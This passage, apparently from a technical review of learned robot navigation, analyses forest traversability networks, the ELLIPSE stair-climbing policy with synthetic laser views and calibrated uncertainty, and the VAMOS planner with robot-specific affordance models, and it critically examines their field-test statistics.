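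A planner wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. One of the planning systems in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* also classified a tree as passable ground. With either method, a separate check for solid objects just ahead could stop the robot before a collision, but the check would have to distinguish a young tree from tall grass.

### Paths that were not there

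Nine interventions came after the network judged wrongly and sent the robot into dangerous terrain. After the tests, Tremblay and colleagues labelled the links at both sites by hand and compared these labels with the network's output.

| Data | Passable links the network rejected | Impassable links the network accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 59 of 4,771 (1.2%) | 2 of 763 (0.3%) |
| Site A | 58 of 779 (7.4%) | 28 of 191 (14.7%) |
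| Site B | 64 of 625 (10.2%) | 29 of 149 (19.5%) |

The network judged almost no impassable links in the training data to be passable, but it made this mistake with about one in six at the two new sites because it had overfitted its training examples. It judged 90 per cent of all links at the new sites correctly. Always answering "passable" would have scored 81 per cent, because most links were passable.

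Rejecting a passable link rarely mattered, because the planner usually had another one nearby. Accepting an impassable link was more serious because it could endanger the robot, though 57 such errors led to only nine interventions. In some cases the robot found a way that was not visible from its starting point. Since wrongly accepting a link is the more serious error, the team could require more certainty before accepting one. This would require no new data, but a threshold set too high would cut off parts of the forest.

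The network also marked one pile of branches as passable or impassable depending on the viewpoint, partly because a large branch stuck out high above the ground and would block the robot only from certain directions. Comparing the network's outputs from several positions would reveal such doubtful spots. The planner could then assign them a higher cost, much as Triest and colleagues do for cells whose cost is uncertain. More demonstrations for the controller would not help, because in these cases it was driving towards the point it had been given.

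### An antenna outside the picture

The robot's GPS antenna stood more than a metre above the ground, out of its cameras' view. The people labelling paths took the antenna's height into account, but the controller had to avoid low branches that were no longer in any of its five frames by the time the antenna reached them.

An example with invented dimensions shows how long the controller would have to remember a branch after losing sight of it. Suppose the camera is 0.5 metres above the ground and sees up to 30 degrees above the horizontal, and the antenna is 0.4 metres behind the camera. A branch 1.1 metres above the ground leaves the picture when it is still about 1 metre ahead, so the robot drives another 1.4 metres before the antenna touches it. That takes 1.4 seconds at full speed and about 5 seconds at the average speed of the tests, but the controller's memory covers only one second.

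Perception also contributed to the five interventions, because no camera covered the antenna. Tremblay and colleagues suggest adding one to monitor the clearance, which would remove the need for memory. A longer history of frames could also work, but it would give the network more past commands to copy. A small local map would store the position and height of each branch without that drawback. Collecting more demonstrations with the same inputs would help little, because the recording would still not show why the operator swerved.

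### Learning path judgements from driving

Labelling thousands of links by hand is slow, and more recent work tries to use records of driving to learn where a robot can go. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Husky along a route through forest and gravel. It used a standard planner instead of a cloned controller, so the results are relevant to the nine wrong path judgements but not to the collisions with small trees.

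The researchers trained four versions of a small network that rates each patch of a camera image. One learned from 2,952 hand-labelled images from public data sets, and the other three learned from recorded drives. The simplest of the three labelled only the strip that the wheels covered in the next two seconds as passable, and took its impassable examples from the ground beyond a margin around that strip. Another used software that outlines objects and surfaces, and labelled a whole surface passable if the strip covered at least 5 per cent of it. Undriven grass then counted as unknown instead of impassable. The last version spread the labels to patches that looked similar.

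| Source of labels | Distance (m) | Interventions | Share driven autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven strip, extended to whole surfaces | 1,126 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Driven strip, extended to similar patches | 1,060 | 3 | 97.7% |
| People | 1,115 | 7 | 96.3% |
| Driven strip only | 1,165 | 8 | 87.5% |

All four runs were on one route on one day. If the human-labelled version and the best version were equally good, a gap as large as 7 against 3 would arise by chance about a third of the time. The human-labelled version had scored highest in the open-loop test on a public set of labelled images, so the field test reversed that order. The labels in the public set came from other places and projects, whereas the McGill labels described what one Husky could cross.

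Bonilla and colleagues attribute part of their result to labels collected by the robot that uses them, but their training drives came from TartanDrive 2.0, a data set recorded with a larger all-terrain vehicle. They warn that labels from a vehicle that can crush a bush will mark the bush as passable for a smaller robot that can't.

Other recent systems use traces left by earlier travellers. In *TRACE* (2026), a Husky followed overgrown forest roads and narrow hiking trails in northern Sweden, where tyre tracks and worn ground mark the way. Off-trail forest has no such marks. Viswanath and colleagues trained their overhead maps on GPS tracks, and 67.5 per cent of the distance these covered was more than 5 metres from any mapped road or trail. A robot could use such a map to avoid a ravine or a lake, but satellite images can't show the logs on the ground under a closed canopy.

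## Staircases: synthetic deviations and calibrated uncertainty

Pomerleau created recovery data for ALVINN by shifting camera images, which works well only where the ground is nearly flat. A laser scanner measures distances, so software can work out what it would have recorded from a slightly different position, even on stairs. *Ellipse* (Dong et al., 2026) used this to train a policy for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. On four unfamiliar staircases, the robot needed one intervention with these synthetic views in its training data and eight without them. The system, ELLIPSE, also estimates how large the error in each prediction might be, and those estimates were far too confident without the synthetic views.

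The team worked at FieldAI, a robotics company. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* (2026) announces a partnership in which FieldAI's software guides Spot around building sites. The announcement does not mention ELLIPSE, but FieldAI has a commercial interest in showing that Spot can navigate on its own.

### Waypoints for a walking robot

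ELLIPSE predicts five waypoints spaced half a metre apart, reaching 2.5 metres ahead. A planner turns them into a forward speed of up to 0.5 metres per second and a turning rate, and Spot's own walking controller moves the legs. The policy therefore learns where to go on the stairs but not where to put the feet. *StairMaster* (2026) deals with foot placement, using reinforcement learning to teach another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to climb hollow stairs as steep as 55 degrees.

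Choosing a path on stairs also involves choosing which way to face. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that the Spot robot could safely walk down stairs only backwards, and that doing so autonomously would have required additional software.

Stairs are uneven ground with little room for error, because a small sideways deviation can put the robot against a handrail. But stairs are firm, and a walking robot has no wheels to spin, so these tests provide no evidence about wheel slip. The Aerospace Controls Laboratory at MIT has studied slip directly, using a planner that allows for uncertain traction. On wheeled and four-legged robots, the planner navigated better than methods that assume no slip.

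Operators drove Spot on 25 staircases. The team used 21 for training and kept four for testing. The policy's only input is a laser scan, which covers more of the surroundings than a camera does and helps on landings, where walls hide the next flight. Software first levels the scan to correct for the tilt of the robot's body. It then discards points more than 10 metres to the front, back or sides, or more than 4 metres above or below, and passes a random 20,000 of the rest to the network.

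### Displaced views from a laser map

The recordings show the robot near the middle of the stairs, heading the right way. Software produces views from other poses, meaning positions and orientations, in four steps:

1. Combine the laser scans from a demonstration into one dense map of the staircase.
2. Choose a pose close to one that the robot actually had.
3. Compute the scan that the laser would have recorded from that pose.
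4. Label it with the operator's later path, expressed as five waypoints relative to the displaced robot.

The displaced pose can be up to 20 centimetres to the side and 5 centimetres up or down. It can also differ by up to 10 degrees in roll, 10 degrees in pitch and 30 degrees in heading. Each recorded example yields eight more. The team did not move the pose forwards or backwards along the path, because this can produce inconsistent scans and because neighbouring frames of the recording already show the stairs from those positions.

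Suppose the operator went straight ahead, so that the first waypoint is 50 centimetres in front of the robot. From a pose 20 centimetres to the right and turned 30 degrees to the right, the same point on the stairs is 33 centimetres ahead and 42 centimetres to the left. The network learns to output that point when it receives the displaced scan, and driving towards it takes the robot back to the operator's path.

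The steps and handrails keep their correct shape in the displaced scan, unlike rocks in a shifted camera image. The map can still have holes where no scan reached, but a shift of 20 centimetres exposes little new surface. As with ALVINN, the label is valid only if the ground between the displaced pose and the operator's path is passable. On stairs it usually is, because a step has the same height across its width, but among boulders the software would have to check that the ground is passable.

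The displaced scans show the same staircase from new angles, so they don't prepare the policy for objects that weren't on it. *A Bayesian Modeling Framework for Estimation and Ground Segmentation of Cluttered Staircases* (2025) reports that Spot had to be driven by remote control to record staircases with boxes and smaller items on them, because the clutter hindered its autonomous navigation.

### Interventions on four staircases

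In the main test, the planner followed the predicted waypoints and ignored the uncertainty estimates. The team compared ELLIPSE with a simpler model that predicts each waypoint's forward and sideways positions independently, and trained each model with and without synthetic views. They also tested BEVFusion, a network that combines the laser with three cameras. They trained it without synthetic views because they could not compute displaced camera images.

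| Policy | A: 7 floors, turns right | B: 10 floors, turns left | C: 10 floors, turns left | D: 7 floors, turns right | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Simpler model, no synthetic views | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Simpler model, synthetic views | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| ELLIPSE, no synthetic views | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| ELLIPSE, synthetic views | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

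On staircase D, ELLIPSE ran into a handrail when trained without synthetic views, which Dong and colleagues attribute to compounding error. When trained with them, it completed the staircase without help and stayed closer to the middle.

The two models together needed 19 interventions without synthetic views and 4 with them. If the views made no difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time. That calculation treats the interventions as independent, which they probably weren't, because the landings in a stairwell are similar and a policy that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the next. Still, both models improved, as the theory of compounding error predicts.

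ELLIPSE's failure rate is much less certain. One intervention in 34 floors is consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a true average of one every six floors.

The table also gives little evidence that predicting the two coordinates together helps. With synthetic views, ELLIPSE needed one intervention and the simpler model three, a difference that chance could easily produce. BEVFusion did no better than ELLIPSE without synthetic views, despite its extra cameras. The team suspects BEVFusion was too slow. It made about four predictions a second, while ELLIPSE made more than ten. At full speed, the robot moves 12.5 centimetres between BEVFusion's predictions and less than 5 centimetres between ELLIPSE's.

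### An ellipse around each waypoint

ELLIPSE surrounds each predicted waypoint with an ellipse that shows where the operator's path might run. A small ellipse means that the network predicts a small error. On a landing, a tilted ellipse is often best. If the network can't predict exactly when the operator would turn right, the true waypoint could be 2 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the right after a late turn, or 1.5 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right after an early one. A tilted ellipse can cover both points and the line between them. The simpler model can't tilt its ellipse, so covering both points means including places where neither turn would lead, one of which may be a wall.

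A prediction can be wrong for two reasons. Operators don't always take the same line, and more data would not remove this variation, called aleatoric uncertainty. The network may also have trained on too few similar examples, which is epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement between several networks, as in EnsembleDAgger, can measure epistemic uncertainty, but the robot then has to run all of them.

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed a method that estimates both kinds with one network in a single pass. For one coordinate, the network outputs a prediction and three further numbers, ν, α and β, from which the two variances follow:

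$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

ν can be read as the number of imaginary observations that support the prediction. If operators' paths vary by 10 centimetres (one standard deviation), the aleatoric variance is 0.01 square metres. With ν = 4, the epistemic variance is a quarter of that, which corresponds to 5 centimetres. With ν = 0.25 it is four times as large, which corresponds to 20 centimetres.

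Training raises the probability that the network gives to the operator's actual waypoint. That probability comes from a Student-t distribution, a bell curve that gives large errors more probability than a normal distribution does. Amini and colleagues add a penalty equal to the size of the error multiplied by the network's estimate of its evidence, 2ν + α. The network is overconfident without this penalty and overestimates its uncertainty if the penalty is too strong. In their benchmark tests, the single network took about a quarter as long as five networks running in parallel.

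ELLIPSE builds on *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and Lavin, 2021), which extends the original method to several coordinates and can represent tilted ellipses. Meinert and Lavin also found a flaw in the original method. The probability of the recorded data depends only on the total spread, and different combinations of the two uncertainties give the same total. With α = 2, for example, the network can output variances of 0.01 and 0.01, or 0.004 and 0.016, and both fit the recorded waypoints equally well. They remove this ambiguity by fixing the ratio between two of the parameters in advance, but the data then no longer determine how the total divides between the two kinds of uncertainty.

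Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, tested the original method on artificial data whose noise had a standard deviation of 3. The network's estimate of the noise peaked at about 0.7, although the width of its overall distribution was about right. Its epistemic uncertainty rose outside the range of the training data, as it should, but they traced this to how quickly training had reduced the error at each point. They concluded that the method is a heuristic whose numbers are meaningful only relative to one another. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites this work as a sign that the method's success is probably an accident of how the networks are optimised.

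ELLIPSE is less exposed to the problem than it might seem, because it draws its ellipses from the total spread and rescales them afterwards. But the method does not guarantee that an ellipse will grow when the robot reaches an unfamiliar position.

### Rescaling the ellipses

If the ellipses are honest, those drawn for 90 per cent probability contain the true waypoint about 90 per cent of the time. For a probability *p*, the ellipse is the set of points *y* that satisfy

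$$(y-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(y-\mu)\le F^{-1}(p)$$

μ is the predicted waypoint and *S* is a matrix that sets the ellipse's shape and size. *F*<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the value that the left side should stay below with probability *p*, according to the Student-t distribution.

To rescale the ellipses, the program takes recordings that the network did not train on and finds, for each true waypoint, the smallest probability whose ellipse contains it. Suppose ten recordings give the values 0.15, 0.30, 0.42, 0.55, 0.63, 0.78, 0.88, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99. Only seven of the ten true waypoints lie inside the ellipse labelled 90 per cent. To contain nine, the program has to use the ellipse that the network labelled 97 per cent. It therefore multiplies *S* by

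$$\frac{F^{-1}(0.97)}{F^{-1}(0.90)}=\frac{19.1}{8.65}\approx 2.2$$

These values are for a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has fairly heavy tails. The length of each axis of the ellipse is multiplied by the square root of 2.2, or about 1.5. An ellipse that extends 30 centimetres from its centre in one direction and 20 in the other grows to about 45 and 30, and its area rises from 0.19 to 0.42 square metres.

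With more recordings, the program fits a curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. The curve can never fall, since a larger ellipse can't contain fewer points. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) recommends it and advises fitting the curve on a separate data set. The method's guarantee holds only if there is enough data and new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

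### Coverage on the stairs

The team fitted the curves on staircases A and B and tested them on C and D. The test data came from runs in which the trained policies drove the robot, so they include positions the policies reached through their own errors. In the table, "clean data" means operators' recordings without synthetic views, and the full method uses synthetic views for both training and rescaling. The target coverage is 90 per cent.

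| Distance along the path (m) | Coverage, clean data (%) | Coverage, full method (%) | Area of ellipse, clean data (m²) | Area of ellipse, full method (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 84 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 58 | 92 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 92 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | 59 | 92 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 | 73 | 90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

With clean data, about half of the nearest waypoints fell outside an ellipse that should have contained nine in ten. Rescaling could not correct this because covariate shift had affected the calibration as well as the policy. The operators had also kept to the middle of the calibration staircases, so those recordings could not be used to measure how large the network's errors became away from the operators' path.

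Using synthetic views only for the rescaling raised coverage to between 73 and 91 per cent, but the ellipses were 18 to 120 per cent larger than with the full method because the network had not learned what to do from displaced positions. The team also recorded an operator deliberately zigzagging and turning sharply on the stairs. On these recordings, the full method's coverage was 88 to 95 per cent, compared with 61 to 73 per cent for clean data.

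The full method's coverage was still below target at the nearest waypoint, which affects the robot's movement most immediately. Coverage was on target at the farthest waypoint, but the predicted region had an area of 0.88 square metres, equal to that of a circle with a radius of 53 centimetres. On a staircase one metre wide, such a circle would reach both sides and give little guidance on where to walk.

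Good coverage alone is also weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate is useful. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) assigned random uncertainties to the predictions of an image-processing network and made them almost perfectly calibrated by rescaling them. Such estimates are right on average but don't indicate which predictions to distrust. The areas in the table show that the ellipses don't achieve their coverage just by being huge. A plot of error against ellipse size for each waypoint would show whether large ellipses go with large errors.

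Dong and colleagues assume that errors at deployment are similar in size to those on the calibration staircases. This was fairly likely in their test, because staircase C has the same number of floors as B and turns the same way, and D matches A in both respects. A spiral staircase or a flight with open steps could cause larger errors. The ellipses would then be too small, and nothing would indicate this.

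One remedy is to keep adjusting the ellipses while the robot works. The team tried this with an online form of conformal prediction, giving it the true waypoint after every prediction. A robot working alone would not have that information. Fitted on clean data, the online method reached 86 to 88 per cent coverage, but its ellipses were larger than the full method's at every distance.

### Following the more certain waypoints

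The planner samples 512 sequences of speed and turning commands and predicts the path that each would produce over five seconds. It favours paths with a low penalty. In the simple version, the penalty rises with the ordinary distance between the path and each waypoint. A more careful version measures that distance relative to the ellipse:

$$d=\sqrt{(y-\mu)^{\top}S^{-1}(y-\mu)}$$

Here *y* is the point on the path where *d* is smallest. Missing a waypoint by 20 centimetres gives a *d* of 2 if the ellipse for *d* = 1 extends 10 centimetres in that direction, and 0.5 if it extends 40. The planner adds up these values for the five current waypoints and those from the last five predictions. If one scan produces a bad prediction, the earlier waypoints still keep the path from shifting.

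In practice, even uncertain waypoints constrained the path too tightly, so the team loosened them further. The program does not change an ellipse if its longest half-axis, ℓ, is at most 0.2 metres. Otherwise it enlarges the ellipse until that half-axis measures ℓ/0.2 metres. For example, a half-axis of 0.4 metres becomes 2 metres, so missing the waypoint by 0.2 metres in that direction adds only 0.1 to the penalty.

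This rule changes abruptly at 20 centimetres. A half-axis of exactly 20 centimetres stays the same, but one of 21 centimetres becomes 1.05 metres, which cuts the waypoint's influence to about a fifth. An expert has to choose the threshold, and a change in the overall size of the ellipses can move many waypoints across it at once.

Dong and colleagues compared four versions of the planner, using the ellipses, the earlier predictions, both or neither. All four completed nearly every run, so success rates could not distinguish them, and the comparison relied only on example paths. In these, the version with both stayed near the waypoints predicted with low uncertainty, while the others sometimes turned too close to a handrail. The fall from eight interventions to one was with the simple planner, so it is evidence for the synthetic views and not for planning with uncertainty. Testing on harder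 staircases or with deliberate pushes could show whether the ellipses prevent collisions.

The ellipses did not help the policy trained without synthetic views. On staircase D, it still steered the robot into an obstacle, even with the careful planner, because it had placed small ellipses around wrong waypoints. Weighting by confidence can do harm in that case. If the ellipse around a wrong waypoint has a half-axis of 10 centimetres, a path that misses the waypoint by 40 centimetres gets a penalty of 4. A path that misses a correct waypoint by the same distance gets a penalty of only 0.2 if the half-axis there is 2 metres. The planner then prefers the path to the wrong waypoint. A rule that stops the robot whenever the ellipses become large would not have prevented this collision, because the ellipses around the wrong waypoints were small.

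## VAMOS: a shared planner checked against each robot's abilities

ELLIPSE relied on the network's own estimate of its errors. *VAMOS* (Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) instead checks proposed paths with a second model, called an affordance model, which learned from a robot's successes and failures in simulation. All robots share one planner, but each has its own affordance model. VAMOS completed 27 of 30 real runs on six courses. But on the only forest course, it did no better than an earlier planner that had learned from cost maps instead of demonstrations.

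### Thirty hours of driving, little of it off-road

The planner is PaliGemma 2, a network with 3 billion parameters that other researchers had already trained on images and text. Guaman Castro and colleagues trained it further on robot recordings.

| Source | Hours | Examples used | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAND, a robot moving among people | 19.5 | 351,200 | 68% |
| CODa, a university campus | 7.8 | 70,500 | 14% |
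| TartanDrive 2, off-road | 2.2 | 79,100 | 15% |
| The team's own recordings with Spot | 0.3 | 11,200 | 2% |

Off-road driving accounts for only 7 per cent of the hours. The VAMOS paper doesn't say who drove each robot, but *GemNav* (Böhm, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAND as teleoperated, so people drove for at least the largest part of the data. *GemNav* also gives the length of the whole SCAND data set as 8.7 hours, which conflicts with the 19.5 hours that VAMOS lists for SCAND's Spot recordings alone. If 8.7 hours is right, the off-road share is about 12 per cent or more.

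Each example pairs an image and a goal with the path the robot then took, drawn as five points in the image. As with the McGill forest controller, the goal is a place the robot later reached. Image points suit pooled data because, unlike steering commands, they mean the same thing for every robot. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) similarly says that outputting coordinates requires spatial reasoning, while outputting velocities also requires accounting for the robot's body.

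Most recorded driving is straight, so the team ranked paths by their length divided by the straight-line distance from start to end, and kept the more winding ones. They discarded the top 3 per cent because errors in the recorded position probably caused the bends.

### From an image to a driven path

1. The program converts the goal, given as a GPS position or a point in space, into a point in the camera image. If the goal is out of view, the robot turns on the spot until it comes into view.
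2. The planner receives the image and the goal's coordinates, and outputs several candidate paths. An operator can add a preference in words, such as taking the ramp.
3. The program projects each path from the image onto the ground.
4. The ability model receives a map of ground heights and gives each point on a path a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that this robot can cross that point in that direction.
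5. Each path gets the lowest score of any of its points, since one impassable spot blocks the whole path.
6. The program picks the path with the highest score, or draws one at random with the odds in favour of high scores.
7. A separate controller steers the robot to the first three or four points, and the program plans again.

If path *j* has the score *F*<sub>j</sub>, the random draw in step 6 selects it with probability

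$$P_j=\frac{e^{F_j/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{F_k/\beta}}$$

where a small β makes the best path almost certain.

Suppose a legged robot and a wheeled robot each stand in front of a short staircase with a ramp beside it. The planner receives the same image for both robots and proposes the same three paths. The scores in this example are invented.

| Path | Legged robot, five points | Lowest | Wheeled robot, five points | Lowest |
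|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up the stairs | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Up the ramp | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Into the wall | 0.95, 0.60, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 |

The legged robot takes the stairs and the wheeled robot takes the ramp. If the program averaged the points instead of taking the lowest, the wheeled robot would take the stairs, which would score 0.76 against 0.74 for the ramp. If the program draws at random with β = 0.1, the legged robot takes the stairs 62 per cent of the time, and the wheeled robot takes the ramp more than 99 per cent of the time.

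### Learning a robot's limits in simulation

To train the ability models, Guaman Castro and colleagues generated 1,000 patches of simulated ground, each 10 metres square. They made equal numbers of five kinds: plain stairs, plain ramps, connected structures of stairs and ramps, smooth mounds, and mounds cut into irregular steps. The plain stairs had steps 5 to 15 centimetres high.

The simulator places the robot on a patch and commands it to move in some direction for a short time. The attempt fails if the robot's speed in that direction drops too low after the first half-second, which usually means it has hit something. It also fails if the robot falls faster than 1 metre per second or tilts by more than 45 degrees. A small network then learns to predict success or failure from the height map, the position and the direction.

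This training supplies the falls and collisions that a careful driver's recordings lack. But the simulated Spot used a walking controller that the team had trained, in place of Boston Dynamics' built-in one, so the ability model learned the limits of a similar robot rather than the one used in the trials. The five kinds of ground also differ only in shape, and the paper describes no mud, loose soil or gravel.

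### Thirty runs on six courses

The main trials compared VAMOS with four other systems on Spot, using three indoor and three outdoor courses that were not in the training data. One was a conventional modular system that maps the ground's shape and plans a path across it. ViPlanner is a learned planner that uses both the shape and the type of ground. NoMaD learned from pooled demonstrations, and NaVILA is a vision-language model that outputs short movement commands in words. Each system ran each course five times.

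| Course | Conventional modules | ViPlanner | NoMaD | NaVILA | VAMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 20 m | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Dim, cluttered atrium, 20 m | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Lab with a large obstacle, 5 m | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Campus with a staircase, 40 m | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Forest with roots and steps, 20 m | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Down a ramp, past vines, 15 m | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
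| **Total of 30** | **16** | **20** | **8** | **3** | **27** |

A successful run could include up to two interventions. VAMOS needed five interventions across its 27 successful runs, two of them in the forest, where ViPlanner needed none. VAMOS's lead over ViPlanner comes from the lab and the ramp, where a large obstacle required planning further ahead. ViPlanner either completed all five runs on a course or failed all five, so the result depended far more on the course than on chance within a run. Six courses are too few to show which system would do better on a new course.

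The forest result is encouraging, but five successes in five runs are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true success rate as low as 48 per cent. The course included irregular concrete paths as well as roots.

### What the ability model contributed

Guaman Castro and colleagues didn't run the six courses without the ability model, so we don't know how much it contributed to those results. They also set the planner's *temperature*, which controls how much its outputs vary, to 0.1 in those trials. At such a low setting, the candidate paths are probably very similar, which leaves the ability model little to choose between.

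The team tested the ability model separately on a staircase with a ramp beside it. The Hound, a wheeled robot that can't climb stairs, took the ramp in six of ten runs without the ability model and in nine of ten with it. Spot reached the top in every run, with or without it. If the ability model made no difference, a gap this large between the Hound's results would still arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time. The team had trained the planner on photographs of the same site, with hand-drawn paths up both the stairs and the ramp, so that it would propose both. The test therefore shows that the ability model can usually pick the right path from good candidates, but it didn't check whether the planner would propose such a path at an unfamiliar site.

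In a third test, Spot had to get round an obstacle. It succeeded in two of ten runs without the ability model and six of ten with it. The abstract's claim of three times higher success comes from this test. The planner ran at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.1, so it produced more bad paths for the ability model to reject. Even if the ability model made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 17 per cent of the time.

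The paper also shows that the planner itself plans badly around people walking nearby and sometimes turns too early or too late behind an obstacle. The team attributes some of the bad turns to reducing each recorded path to five evenly spaced points, which can cut off a corner.

### Bad paths that pass the check

The ability model can reject a path over a step the robot can't climb or through a solid obstacle, but it only ranks the paths it receives. The VAMOS paper describes no minimum score below which the robot stops, so if the three best candidates score 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the robot follows the one that scores 0.20. Other recent planners can return no path. *Learning Language-Conditioned Traversability Representations for Adaptive Visual Navigation* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first checks whether any route suits the robot named in the instruction, and draws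 a path only if one does.

The planner and the ability model use different sensor data, so they often make different mistakes. Flat mud and flat gravel look the same on the ability model's height map, but they differ in colour, so a planner trained on drivers who avoided mud may steer around the mud. Neither model can detect a rock hidden in tall grass, and the ability model may reject a safe path through the grass.

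Projecting paths onto the ground adds another error. The paper describes a projection onto a ground plane, and if that plane is level with the robot's feet, the method has the same flat-ground problem as ALVINN's shifted images. If the camera is 80 centimetres up and the planner marks a point 3 metres ahead, on ground 40 centimetres higher than the robot's, the line of sight through that point meets the level plane 6 metres away. The ability model then scores a place twice as far away as the marked point. Spot still climbed the campus staircase despite this error, but on a boulder field the two places could be very different.

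The last weakness is any difference between the simulator and the real ground. A slope of loose stones has the same shape as a solid ramp, so a model trained only on firm ground gives both the same score. Measurements from the real robot could correct this. *PIVOT* (2026) uses them to adjust a vision-language model's estimates of how passable the ground is, and its robot drove about 6.4 kilometres off-road in five rounds of a mixed route. *CrossTracer* (2026) instead gives its path model the robot's identity as an input, so replacing the robot requires no second model, but nothing checks the path independently.

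### GNM, ViNT and their successors on rough ground

NoMaD belongs to a family of models trained by behavioural cloning on recordings pooled from many robots. The first, GNM, was trained on recordings from six robots to output waypoints that any of them could follow. ViNT replaced part of GNM's network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and NoMaD added a diffusion process that can produce several different paths. All three steer towards a goal shown in a photograph. For longer routes they need a series of photographs taken along the way, so someone has to drive the route first.

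In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested GNM, ViNT, NoMaD and two later models on real robots without further training. On a 19-metre route across a snowy car park, GNM ended about 1.1 metres from the goal on average, while ViNT and NoMaD ended about 10 metres away. The newer models did worse, although snow on a car park changes the ground's appearance more than its shape. Most of the models also collided with objects in ordinary offices. The researchers blame these failures on models that don't reason explicitly about shape and training data that contains too few collisions and recoveries.

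In *MAMMOTH*, Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram (2026) tested NoMaD on harder terrain, which was cluttered and forest-like, without clear trails. They trained one version from scratch on about nine hours of off-road driving and fine-tuned another on the same data. Their own model also uses a laser scanner and a thermal camera. It proposes eight paths and ranks them by predicted roughness, which it learned from the vertical shaking of real vehicles.

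| Model | Collisions per minute, by day | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| NoMaD, trained from scratch off-road | 1.3 | 17% |
| NoMaD, fine-tuned off-road | 2.1 | 20% |
| MAMMOTH without roughness scores | 1.2 | 33% |
| MAMMOTH | 0.7 | 33% |

At the robot's average speed of 0.8 metres per second, 0.7 collisions a minute is one every 69 metres. The roughness scores reduced collisions but didn't help the robot reach more goals. Like VAMOS's ability model, they rank paths by how the ground affects a vehicle. The scores come from real ground, so they reflect the true effects of mud and loose stones, but they cover only ground that a driver chose to cross.

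Böhm and colleagues had better results in open woodland. Their model, trained only on SCAND, reached the goal in all seven runs with the legged robot ANYmal and both runs with Spot, on hillside routes of 25 to 30 metres. These counts include only "uninterrupted" runs. Böhm and colleagues don't report how many other runs there were, and they didn't test a competing model on the same routes. A small wheeled rover stopped at the goal in two of three runs.

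The VAMOS experiments also test the averaging problem directly. With a row of obstacles across the route, a version that output a single number for each coordinate drove into the obstacles in all ten runs, while a version trained on the same data to assign probabilities to 64 possible values got past in all ten. The program then takes the probability-weighted average of those values, so equal peaks to the left and right would still send the robot straight ahead. The network must therefore have put most of the probability on one side.

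### More scenes or fewer failures

Pooling recordings made VAMOS's planner slightly more accurate on held-out data from all four sources, including TartanDrive 2. This was an open-loop test, and the team didn't compare pooled and separate training on a real robot. In the same kind of test, training on all available recordings gave worse results than training on the selected mix, and adding 3.7 hours of video from a person walking around the test area reduced accuracy. The software that traced the walker's path often lost track behind obstacles, which left mostly short, straight examples.

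OmniVLA, trained on 9,500 hours of data, drove straight at obstacles that Böhm and colleagues' model avoided after training on 8.7 hours. The two networks differ in other ways, so the result shows only that a thousand times more data doesn't guarantee better driving. In Kotian and colleagues' forest tests, the fine-tuned NoMaD collided more often than the one trained from scratch. The fine-tuned version probably started from the published model, in which case its earlier training on pooled recordings didn't reduce collisions. But it was trained for only 5 passes through the off-road data instead of 30, which may explain the difference.

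Pooling data has clearly let one model handle more places and robots, but there is no good evidence that it has made failures on rough ground rarer. More hours of the same kind of driving may not change this, because particular kinds of example are missing. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments*, point out that at a fork a recording shows only the branch the driver took, so the model learns nothing about whether the other was passable. To fill this gap, they also train on many routes planned across maps made from satellite images. This reduced interventions on a full-size all-terrain vehicle.

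## Detecting unfamiliar situations and stopping safely

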